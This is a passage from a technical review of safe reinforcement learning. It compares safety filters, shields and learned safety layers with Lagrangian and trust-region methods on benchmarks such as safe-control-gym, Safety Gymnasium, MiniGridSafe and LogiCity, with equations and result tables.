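$$\ddot{x} = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m}, \qquad \ddot{z} = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot{\theta} = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I},$$

where $x$ and $z$ are the horizontal and vertical positions, $\theta$ is the tilt, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the thrusts of the two motor pairs, $m$ is the mass, $I$ the moment of inertia, $d$ the lever arm and $g$ gravity. A linear-quadratic regulator needs the derivatives of these equations at hover, and a predictive filter plans with them. PPO and SAC ignore them.

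The user writes constraints as inequalities on the state, the action or both, and the environment returns their values at every step. The user can also randomise the starting state and physical parameters such as masses and lengths, add noise, steps or impulses to the actions or measurements, and apply outside forces such as wind. A configuration file stores all these settings so that another team can repeat the experiment. Two earlier suites, OpenAI's safety-gym and Google's realworldrl-suite, also check constraints, but neither provides the equations.

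The first release had three systems, all unstable without control. In the cart-pole, the controller balances a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart along a track. The 1D quadrotor moves only up and down, and the 2D quadrotor is the one in the equations above. Each system has two tasks, stabilisation at a fixed point and tracking a reference that moves along a circle, a sine wave, a figure-eight or a square. The quadratic cost is the sum of squared deviations from the reference, and the learning agent's reward is the negative of that cost.

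### Control error, data and violations

Yuan and colleagues compared a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), PPO, SAC and GP-MPC, a predictive controller that corrects its model from data using a Gaussian process. This statistical method also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and GP-MPC tightens the constraints where the predictions are uncertain. They present their results as curves, so many findings can be given only as rough magnitudes.

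All the controllers stabilised the cart-pole and flew the quadrotor around a circle of one metre radius. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC moved almost exactly like an LQR with the true physical parameters, although its starting model overestimated them. On the quadrotor, PPO and SAC oscillated slowly around the reference, and the LQR made fairly large errors because it uses a linear approximation of the dynamics. At a tilt of 30 degrees, for example, hover thrust supports only 87% of the quadrotor's weight, while the linear model predicts no loss of lift.

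The methods differed most in how much data they needed. GP-MPC performed as well before any training as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated flight or balancing, and it reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. After training, both agents came close to GP-MPC on the cart-pole, and PPO also matched it on the quadrotor. Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's advantage largely to its reasonable starting model, so the comparison reflects the value of prior knowledge as much as the quality of the learning methods.

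To compare constraint violations on the cart-pole, safe-control-gym added two methods that correct the policy's actions. One is a projection based on a control barrier function, which started from the same overestimated model and learned the error from data. The other is PPO with a "safety layer" that learns the constraints from data without any model. This report calls it the learned linear layer, because no verifier checks the actions and so it is not a safety layer in the sense used here. GP-MPC and the barrier function needed far fewer training examples than the learned layer to reduce violations, but all three ended at a similar level. Plain PPO also improved with training but never matched GP-MPC or the barrier function.

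The Munich benchmark had no task in which safety and reward conflict. Yuan and colleagues created one by giving the 2D quadrotor a reference path that runs outside its permitted region. GP-MPC stayed within the limits and tracked the path as well as those limits allowed. A linear predictive controller with the overestimated parameters did worse, and PPO with the learned linear layer struggled to balance tracking against the limits. The test included neither of the framework's safety filters.

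The robustness tests changed the cart-pole's pole length or added random noise to the force on the cart. They gave different rankings for the two kinds of error:

- When the pole length changed, LQR and GP-MPC suffered less than the model-free agents, presumably because even an inexact model carries over to similar systems. PPO became more robust after training with random pole lengths.
- When the force was noisy, RAP did well. This algorithm trains the policy against a group of adversaries that disturb its actions, and it coped less well with a changed pole.

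Yuan and colleagues write that LQR and GP-MPC are "no less resilient" to noise than PPO or RAP, but they may have meant "no more resilient", because they then explain why noise hurt GP-MPC. GP-MPC ran at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which let the noise build up between decisions. The robustness tests did not include any safety filters.

### The three experiments in the Toronto review

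Brunke and colleagues used the same framework to illustrate one method from each branch of their review, and they state that the results should not serve as a ranking. In the first experiment, a linear predictive controller and GP-MPC both started with a model of the 2D quadrotor whose mass and moment of inertia were 1.5 times the true values. The linear controller predicted that the drone would respond slowly to full thrust, but the real drone was lighter and soon crossed the position limit. After learning from 800 data points covering 80 seconds, GP-MPC kept the drone inside the limit by a margin that grew with the uncertainty of its predictions.

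In the second experiment, three versions of PPO learned to balance the cart-pole while keeping the cart within a permitted stretch of track: plain PPO, PPO with cost shaping (a penalty when the cart came close to the limit), and PPO with the learned linear layer. Any violation ended the episode, and each version trained on more than nine hours of simulated time, with ten random seeds. All three reached about the same performance. Cost shaping caused far fewer violations than plain PPO, and the learned linear layer caused fewer still without slowing the learning. But the layer needed careful tuning, particularly of the setting that determines how early it reacts near a limit.

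Nine hours is about 400 times the 80 seconds that GP-MPC needed. The ratio is only rough because the two experiments used different systems, but it agrees with the data comparison by Yuan and colleagues.

The third experiment added a predictive filter to a deliberately imperfect PPO policy. The policy broke the cart-pole's constraints on its own but stayed within them with the filter, which changed actions mostly near the edge of the permitted region. The experiment is a proof of concept with one policy and includes no figure for the reward lost.

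### Why the learned linear layer gives no hard guarantee

The learned linear layer comes from a method that Dalal and colleagues published in 2018. Before the policy trains, a neural network learns how an action changes each constrained quantity over one time step, using the approximation

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the constrained quantity in the current state, $c(s')$ is its value one step later, and $g(s)$ is the network's output. The layer projects the policy's action to the closest action for which the predicted $c(s')$ stays within its limit. The network remains fixed while the policy learns.

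This projection has no verifier. The network may be wrong, especially in states that were rare in its training data, and nothing bounds its error. Strong actions may also have nonlinear effects. Even with perfect predictions, the layer could miss later constraint violations because it looks only one step ahead.

The car driving towards a wall shows why checking only the next step isn't enough. At 20 metres per second, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, it covers 2 metres per step. At 30 metres from the wall a crash is already unavoidable, but every action passes the check because the car will still be about 28 metres away at the next step. The layer first rejects an action when the car is about 2 metres from the wall, where full braking shortens the next step by only 2.5 centimetres.

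A safety margin helps, but no fixed size suits every speed. A 40-metre margin would be about right at 20 metres per second, but it would also keep a car at walking pace 40 metres from the wall. An invariant set avoids this because it accounts for speed.

### Training with the filter switched on

The PPO policy in the review's third experiment had trained without its filter. A policy of this kind may keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps pushing back, which produces jerky control known as chattering. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig tested whether training with the filter active prevents this. They made three changes to PPO's training:

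- The predictive filter corrects every action during training, while PPO records its own proposal, as in the naive record of the Munich benchmark.
- A penalty of $\alpha\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$ lowers the reward, where $\tilde a$ is the corrected action.
- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

The simulated task used a quadrotor in 3D, with 12 state variables and four thrust inputs. It had to fly a figure-eight within 5 seconds, with 50 decisions per second. Each step earned a reward of up to 1, so the highest possible return was 250. The position limits were 5% narrower than the figure, so a quadrotor that followed it perfectly would violate them. The researchers trained every version with five seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states.

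The baselines trained without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each constraint violation. The table gives the trained policies' returns with and without the filter. "Input roughness" measures how fast the commands change, and lower values mean smoother flight.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input roughness | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
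|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

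The best filtered version scored 7% higher than plain PPO with a filter added afterwards, but only 2% higher than the best baseline with a violation penalty. The returns had standard deviations of about 14, so the 2% gap means little. Training with the filter prevented violations during training much more clearly than it improved the final return.

It also reduced the number of interactions needed for training. Agents that trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than plain PPO, and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions. Since each step took five times as long, reaching 200 in simulation still needed about twice the computing time. The trade-off would be better on a real drone, where flying is more of a constraint than computing. In a small example from *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial that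 Schoellig co-wrote, a DQN agent also learned to swing up a cart-pole with fewer interactions when a barrier-function filter kept the cart within its limits.

The researchers also tried every combination of the three changes. Correcting the actions removed nearly all violations, the safe starting states sped up learning considerably, and the penalty made the flight smoother and raised the return. Combining all three gave the highest return and the fewest violations.

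The paper reports no intervention rate, but the returns without the filter show how much each policy relied on it. With $\alpha = 1$, removing the filter cut the return from 214 to 31. With $\alpha = 10$, the average return stayed the same, although the spread between runs rose to 50. Every policy violated constraints without the filter, whatever the penalty. Wang's motorway agent also relied on its projection much less after training with a penalty. PPO tolerated a wide range of penalty weights here, whereas Markgraf and colleagues found that a large penalty ruined TD3's return on the pendulum.

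The remaining 0.22% of violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the state limits, with a high penalty for doing so. They allowed this because a predictive filter's optimisation problem sometimes has no solution. No violations occurred in the final simulated tests, but a filter with softened limits no longer gives a hard guarantee. Such choices rarely get much attention. According to *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026), researchers seldom report how fallback rules, the criteria for accepting a solver's answer and computing delays together affect a quadrotor's tracking.

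Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested two heuristic methods on this task, the learned linear layer and CPO. Neither converged, which they attributed to the number of state variables and the difficulty of staying safe. The learned layer had succeeded on the cart-pole, which is an easier system.

### On a real quadrotor

For the real-world test, policies were trained in a simulator that also ran the drone's own control software, then flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. Each policy chose roll and pitch angles 25 times a second and had to fly a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The highest possible return was 375, and each policy flew five times.

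| Training | Return | Input roughness | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over plain PPO, but the gain over the baseline with a violation penalty was again much smaller. The reported gain of up to 1.5% over this baseline and the reported 7% increase in input roughness come from different policies. The policy with the best return had 39% rougher inputs, and the one with 7% rougher inputs had a lower return than the baseline. Training with a simple violation penalty and adding a filter for the flight did about as well on this task as training with the filter.

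The flights also show how a theoretical guarantee weakens in practice. The filter plans with an assumed bound on the model's error. The largest error the researchers measured was 0.127, but they considered many of the large values outliers and set the bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. This bound doesn't cover the worst errors they measured. Their table lists violations in training but not in the flights, so the flights provide evidence about reward and smoothness but little about safety.

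### Later studies and the layers still missing

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the framework's quadrotor model in one of the four simulated tasks in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. The drone starts 1.7 metres from a target and learns to fly to it with SAC, in a space 10 by 10 metres and 5 metres high.

Their own method, AutoSafe, mixes the policy's action with that of a fail-safe controller:

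$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

The safety margin $\Delta$ is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge, and the network learns the sharpness $p$. With $p=5$, the fail-safe controller has a weight of 8% halfway to the edge, 60% at a margin of 0.1 and 100% at the edge. AutoSafe is thus a gradual form of fail-safe replacement. The guarantee depends on the complete takeover at the edge, because only then is the executed action certified. The gradual blending gives the policy a learning signal, which ordinary replacement cuts off because the executed action no longer depends on the policy's proposal.

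The table shows the quadrotor results, averaged over five seeds. Each episode has at most 1,000 steps with a reward of up to 1 per step.

| Method | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no layer | 0.6 | 2,437 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.0 | 262,756 |
| Fail-safe replacement | 17.5 | 50 |
| Projection, control barrier function | 132.4 | 877 |
| AutoSafe | 740.8 | 0 |

AutoSafe was the only method that reliably learned the task. A drone that hovered at its starting point would earn about 50, more than the agent with ordinary replacement. AutoSafe's lead depends partly on when the fail-safe controller takes over, and the table uses the threshold at which AutoSafe had its best return. When the controller took over as late as possible, AutoSafe averaged 498.0 with one violation, while ordinary replacement averaged 142.9 and varied very widely between seeds.

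Cao and colleagues computed their safe set from a linear model of a nonlinear drone, which probably explains the violations under replacement.

The projection result has a more basic problem. The layer uses the distance to each limit as its barrier function, for example $h = 5 - x$. The rate at which this $h$ changes depends only on the drone's velocity, which thrust can't change instantly. The condition on $\dot h$ therefore doesn't contain the action, so it holds or fails whatever the policy proposes. In the car example, $h$ included the braking distance for this reason. Cao and colleagues observed that the optimisation often had no solution near the edge, and blame sensitivity to parameter settings. The formula they print suggests that more tuning would not have helped, so the 877 violations are not evidence against projection in general.

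safe-control-gym includes a narrow range of safety layers. Its README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists the learned linear layer among the controllers and names two safety filters, model predictive safety certification and control barrier functions, both of which are projections. The list contains no action masking, sampled replacement or fail-safe replacement. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) groups safe-control-gym with OmniSafe, another benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning, and names separate tools for simulating many drones in parallel and for control barrier functions.

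*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists what a benchmark should compare besides task performance: the data and prior knowledge a method needs, its computing time per decision, robustness, safety and generalisation. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues cover most of this list, but not computing time.

Repeating the Munich comparison on this framework would require new code for a mask, both kinds of replacement, and an invariant set shared by all the layers. The symbolic equations are a good starting point for a verifier to compute that set. The disturbances would also have to change, because the robustness tests use normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, and a robust control invariant set exists only for bounded disturbances.

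## Verified safety layers against Lagrangian and trust-region training

Most of the comparisons so far are between safety layers, or between a safety layer and an unprotected agent. When the Toronto researchers added CPO to their quadrotor test, it never converged, so the test gave little evidence about how the two approaches compare. A few newer experiments compare safety layers, or similar methods, with Lagrangian and trust-region methods on tasks that both can learn. Their results depend heavily on what each method has to achieve.

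### No violations, or few on average

CPO and Lagrangian methods allow an agent to use its full cost budget in every episode, while a safety layer has to prevent every violation. Counting violations therefore favors the safety layer, since the budget methods have no reason to stay below their limit, but comparing rewards favors the budget methods whenever using the budget increases reward, for example when the shortest route crosses a forbidden area.

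With a budget of zero, the two requirements coincide. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. Lagrangian training works poorly in this case because the penalty factor rises with every violation and can't fall. If the factor's step size is small, the agent commits many violations before the penalty has much effect. If the step size is large, the penalty may outweigh the reward before the agent has learned to earn any.

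### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a safety filter does not lower the reward an agent can eventually reach if the filter is as permissive as safety allows. Many researchers expect safety layers to lower this reward. The paper, by Donggeon David Oh, Duy Nguyen, Haimin Hu and Jaime Fernández Fisac, was a 2025 preprint and appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

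Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest control invariant set that contains no failures, and call an action safe if it can't lead out of this set. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves proposals that are already safe unchanged.

The proof compares two equations. The value of the best safe policy satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathbb{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \bigr\},$$

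and the value of the best policy trained behind the filter satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)] \bigr\}.$$

As $a$ runs through all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions, so the equations are identical, and discounting gives them a unique solution. A policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with the filter in place is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

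The theorem has several conditions:

- Every training episode starts inside $\Omega^*$.
- The system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists.
- The learning algorithm would also converge on an ordinary Markov decision process, which usually requires it to explore widely enough.

The comparison is with the best *safe* policy. A car with a perfect filter may still arrive later than a reckless one.

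The third condition is the hardest to meet, because verifiers normally find only part of $\Omega^*$. If the safe actions range over $[-0.6, 0.6]$, the verifier can confirm only $[-0.4, 0.4]$, and the best action is 0.5, then the agent cannot take the best action however long it trains. The theorem also gives no bound on learning speed. In the experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, agents whose actions were projected got stuck because of action aliasing, although better policies were available.

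The theorem doesn't help to choose between masking, projection and replacement either. The argument about the two maxima requires only that the agent can still reach every safe action. It also holds for a mask that maps the action space onto the whole safe set, even though that mask changes proposed actions that were already safe.

### A simulated car in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theory in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks for constrained reinforcement learning. The agent controls a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed point inside a walled square while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. Touching a pillar or crossing a wall counts as a violation.

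The car's observations have 72 dimensions in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for the standard numerical method of computing $\Omega^*$. The researchers therefore learned an approximation with reinforcement learning. For two million simulator steps, they trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, together with a value function that estimates how safe a state is. From these they built two filters, both of which are forms of fail-safe replacement:

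- The value filter accepts a proposed action if the learned value function rates it as safe enough. It has no guarantee, because the network can be wrong.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the car comes practically to a standstill within that time, and otherwise executes the fallback.

Oh and colleagues call the rollout filter provably valid because nothing else in the arena moves, so a car that has stopped stays safe, and the filter accepts an action only after simulating the fallback bringing the car to a stop. This argument needs the rollout to predict the environment exactly, which is easy when the same simulator runs both, but it would not cover a real car whose wheels slip. The rollout filter is also not perfect in the theorem's sense, since it rejects any safe action after which the learned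 fallback can't stop in time. The experiment therefore can't confirm the theorem's claim about optimal reward, only show that a good filter didn't hinder training.

The baselines were CPO and an ordinary SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation, so it lost all later reward. Every method trained with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The paper gives the results as curves.

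| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout filter | 0 | 0 | level with SAC | highest |
| SAC, value filter | some | some | level with SAC | level with SAC |
| SAC | second most | most | – | – |
| CPO | most | second most | much lower | close to nothing |

When trained until it converged, CPO caught up with the others on Goal and with plain SAC on Circle, but it committed further violations. Fast driving near a wall earns the most reward on Circle, so an unprotected agent crashes often while it learns. The rollout filter removes those attempts, which probably explains why its agent learned faster there. On Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter had less to remove.

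The comparison favours the filters in an important way, because the violation counts exclude the two million steps spent learning the filter, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy used. Those steps take place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and one filter can serve many tasks in the same arena. But an engineer who had to learn the filter on the real car would have to count the crashes along the way. CPO also learns only from its newest data, so 100,000 steps suit it much less than SAC. The experiment had no Lagrangian baseline, although Lagrangian methods are the most common competitors.

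### ProSh, a shield that enforces a budget

A shield can also be designed to keep a policy within a cost budget. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) motivates this with a small decision problem that has a cost budget of 0.5. The best policy within the budget takes a risky action half the time and a safe one otherwise, which gives an expected reward of 0.5. A classic shield would block the risky action altogether.

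ProSh adds a remaining budget to the agent's state, which is the expected cost that the agent may still incur. A second network, the backup critic, learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The policy proposes two actions with a probability for each and assigns each action a share of the budget. The share may not be lower than the critic's estimate for that action. If the average share exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.

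Suppose the policy proposes an action with an expected cost of 20, the safest action costs 4, and the remaining budget is 10. Ignoring discounting, the shield picks the safest action with probability $\lambda$ such that

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 20 + \lambda \cdot 4 = 10,$$

which gives $\lambda = 0.625$. The risky action still goes ahead in 37.5% of cases.

The guarantee bounds the expected discounted cost. Starting from a budget $x_0$ that is large enough to be achievable, it is at most

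$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 allows the agent to exceed the budget by 10. The bound therefore has little force early in training, when the critic is still poor, and it never rules out an expensive single episode. No verifier checks the actions, so ProSh is not a safety layer in the strict sense. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

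Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five methods on six Safety Gymnasium tasks. Two are Lagrangian methods based on TD3, one with the ordinary multiplier update and one with the damped version (PID-Lagrangian). CPO and FOCOPS are trust-region methods. PPO-Saute adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and reshapes the reward based on it. The researchers trained every method with three seeds. The table summarises how they describe their curves.

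| Task and budget | ProSh's cost | Also within budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with speed limit, 10 | within budget throughout | PPO-Saute, apparently PID-Lagrangian | ProSh above all on-policy methods, level with PID-Lagrangian |
| Hopper with speed limit, 10 | within budget throughout | PPO-Saute | PPO-Saute highest |
| Point robot, Circle, 10 | within budget after a few steps | PPO-Saute | ProSh level with CPO and FOCOPS |
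| Car, Circle, 10 | within budget after a few steps | PPO-Saute | CPO and FOCOPS very slightly higher |
| Point robot, Goal, 5 | within budget on average | PPO-Saute, with a tiny reward | CPO and FOCOPS higher |
| Car, Goal, 5 | over budget only if the spread between runs counts | PPO-Saute, with a tiny reward | CPO and FOCOPS slightly higher |

ProSh stayed within the budget much more reliably than the Lagrangian and trust-region methods, and on four tasks it lost little or no reward by doing so. On the two Goal tasks, where the robot has to steer around hazards, CPO and FOCOPS got more reward by exceeding the budget. PPO-Saute stayed within the budget on every task and got the highest reward on Hopper, so ProSh's advantage over it comes from the other tasks.

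Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran the baselines with the settings that the software library OmniSafe supplies for each task, and did not tune them for the budgets of 5 and 10. A later study that tuned a Lagrangian method showed how much tuning matters for it.

### How model checking turns a threshold into a mask

Probabilistic model checking can calculate the exact risk of every action in a small environment with a finite number of states and actions. Most shields in the formal-methods literature are built with it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the procedure and provides a Python library for it, TempestPy.

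The user writes down a model with the probability of every transition, a safety property such as "never reach lava", and a threshold $\delta$. The model checker then computes the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from each state. This probability is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$p(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s').$$

The risk of an action is the probability of an accident if the agent takes that action once and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

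$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s').$$

The mask allows an action if its risk is at most $\delta$. If no action passes, TempestPy allows only the least risky ones.

Imagine a robot on an icy slope above a cliff. Row 1 is next to the edge, row 2 is one step further inland, and row 3 is dry ground on which the robot can stay safe forever. On the ice, the robot slips one row towards the edge with probability 0.1, whatever it does. Otherwise it moves as intended, either ahead along its row or one row inland. Solving the equations gives $p = 0.110$ in row 1 and $p = 0.011$ in row 2, and the following risks:

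| Position | Ahead | Inland |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.199 | 0.110 |
| Row 2 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

With $\delta = 0.05$, the shield allows both actions in row 2 but neither in row 1, where it forces the robot inland. With $\delta = 0.015$, it also stops the robot from walking along row 2.

The threshold limits the risk of a single decision, not of a whole episode. With $\delta = 0.05$, the robot may walk ahead in row 2 any number of times. Each time, it has a 10% chance of slipping to row 1 and, from there, a 10% chance of falling before it gets back. After 50 such moves, the probability that it has fallen is about 39%.

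The mask is a safety layer in the strict sense only if its threshold is zero and the robot starts in a state where some action has zero risk. If opponents' behaviour is unknown, the model checker can treat the environment as a game and calculate the risk under their worst-case behaviour.

TempestPy can also use the same risk values for action replacement, which works with any learning algorithm, whereas masking requires one that accepts masks.

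### MiniGridSafe with and without a shield

Writing the model is usually the hardest part of this procedure. Pranger and Könighofer therefore extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving opponents. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, automatically generates the model from the environment's definition, so the two agree by construction. The user then computes the risks once before training and wraps the environment so that PPO receives the mask at every step.

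One study compared PPO with and without a shield in two worlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a slip probability of 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

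In the second world, an opponent patrols the route to the goal, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 if caught. The shield had a threshold of zero and modeled the opponent as always making the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture and its reward stayed low.

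The unprotected agent received a penalty for each accident, so this is a comparison with the simplest heuristic method, without a Lagrangian method or a sweep over penalty sizes. The shield also had access to all of the world's transition probabilities, which PPO had to learn by trial and error. Current shields from this tool handle only small worlds, because the model checker stores every state individually.

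### Safety rules against a tuned Lagrangian

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, put more work into their baselines. Their shield needs only rules that give the probability that the next step is safe, not the full transition model. An earlier method, probabilistic logic shielding, produces a soft mask by using this probability in the masking formula in place of the safety function's 0 or 1. If two equally likely actions have safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mask makes the agent choose them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it still takes the dangerous one a tenth of the time. If both actions are equally dangerous, the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged.

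One-step rules miss dangers further ahead. The new method applies the soft mask to options, which are fixed sequences of moves such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". A critic learns the probability that an entire option will pass without a violation, either before the policy trains or alongside it. Like ProSh, the method relies on a learned estimate and has no hard guarantee.

The tests used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. The large map adds a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. On the smaller, stochastic map, the agent repeats its previous move with a probability of 0.3. An episode ends at the first violation. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds.

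On the large map, the agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. The agent whose critic learned during training had 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent that chose among the same options, and 87% fewer than an agent with options but no safety method. Those were the only two baselines that solved the task. On the stochastic map, where every method solved the task, the agent whose critic learned during training had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, 79% fewer than an agent with a fixed penalty, and 75% fewer than one-step logic shielding. The pretrained version had 98% to 99% fewer, but its critic had already learned from the same map before policy training began.

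Before the comparison, Ascari and colleagues tried six penalty sizes and sixteen combinations of settings for the Lagrangian agent on each map. The table shows the Lagrangian agent's results on the large map. Each cell gives the return and then the number of violations during training, both averaged over three runs. A run that solves the task has a return of about 0.61.

| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
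|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 / 817 | 0.405 / 638 | 0.203 / 370 | 0.000 / 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608 / 828 | 0.602 / 773 | 0.094 / 339 | 0.000 / 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.609 / 864 | 0.408 / 593 | 0.101 / 329 | 0.000 / 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.610 / 835 | 0.606 / 832 | 0.402 / 481 | 0.164 / 350 |

No setting achieved both a high return and few violations, and the step size of the penalty factor mattered far more than the cost limit. With a cost limit of zero, the agent solved the task but committed 817 violations when the step size was small, and committed 206 but never reached the goal when it was large. The returns of 0.405 and 0.203 are about two thirds and one third of 0.607, which suggests that two of three runs succeeded in the first case and one of three in the second.

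The researchers chose a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. They tuned the fixed penalty in the same way, but on the large map all six values gave a return of zero. Because of the sweep, this study provides stronger evidence against Lagrangian training than a test with default settings would. On the stochastic map, the sixteen combinations had between 77 and 95 violations, so tuning would not have eliminated an 80% gap.

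The shield still had more information than the Lagrangian agent. Its rules identify a pedestrian or a forbidden cell next to the agent before the agent moves, and its sensors are noise-free. The Lagrangian agent learns about the danger only from a cost after the violation. The comparison with one-step logic shielding is fairer in this respect because that method used the same rules, although it had to choose single moves instead of options.

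### Dividing a risk budget over an episode

Small permitted risks add up, as in the example of the robot on the ice. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes a method that limits the risk over the whole episode. The user sets $\epsilon$, the largest acceptable probability of ever breaking the safety rule, and the method gives each time step a threshold $\epsilon_t$, with the thresholds adding up to at most $\epsilon$. The agent takes the task policy's action if handing control to a separate backup policy afterwards would keep the probability of a violation below $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The episode's total risk then stays below $\epsilon$, however bad the task policy is.

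Splitting the allowed risk evenly across steps is very cautious. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 100 steps, each step may carry a risk of at most 0.0005, so the robot could never choose its own moves on the ice. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore prefer to track the remaining allowed risk, subtracting only the immediate chance of a violation at each step.

RecReg also handles rules that depend on the past, such as "don't enter the kitchen after handling waste until you have washed". It adds a small automaton that tracks which part of the rule currently applies, and includes the automaton's state in the agent's state.

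Unlike the learning records in the Munich benchmark, RecReg's record assigns a value of zero to any action the shield rejects. Because all rewards are zero or positive, the policy learns to prefer permitted actions. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the naive record, which credits the proposed action with the result of its replacement, can leave a policy stuck proposing unsafe actions.

RecReg was compared with seven other methods, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, a trust-region algorithm, on small grid worlds and similar tasks, including a version of Pacman. With ten seeds per task, RecReg reached the required safety probability on almost every task and fell short mainly in the larger worlds. The baselines met the requirement less consistently, and those that did often earned less reward.

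The requirement was a probability of violation-free episodes, which is also RecReg's objective. A cost budget can express it too. If each violation has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected cost, so a budget of $\epsilon$ would keep that probability at or below $\epsilon$. But this budget may be stricter than necessary. An agent that breaks the rule ten times in each of 4% of its episodes, and never in the rest, has an expected cost of 0.4 per episode, although 96% of its episodes are clean.

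Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RecReg with ProbShield, an earlier shield that lets the policy distribute the permitted risk over the possible next states. Both methods used the exact transition probabilities.

| Task | Required safety | RecReg: return / safety | ProbShield: return / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
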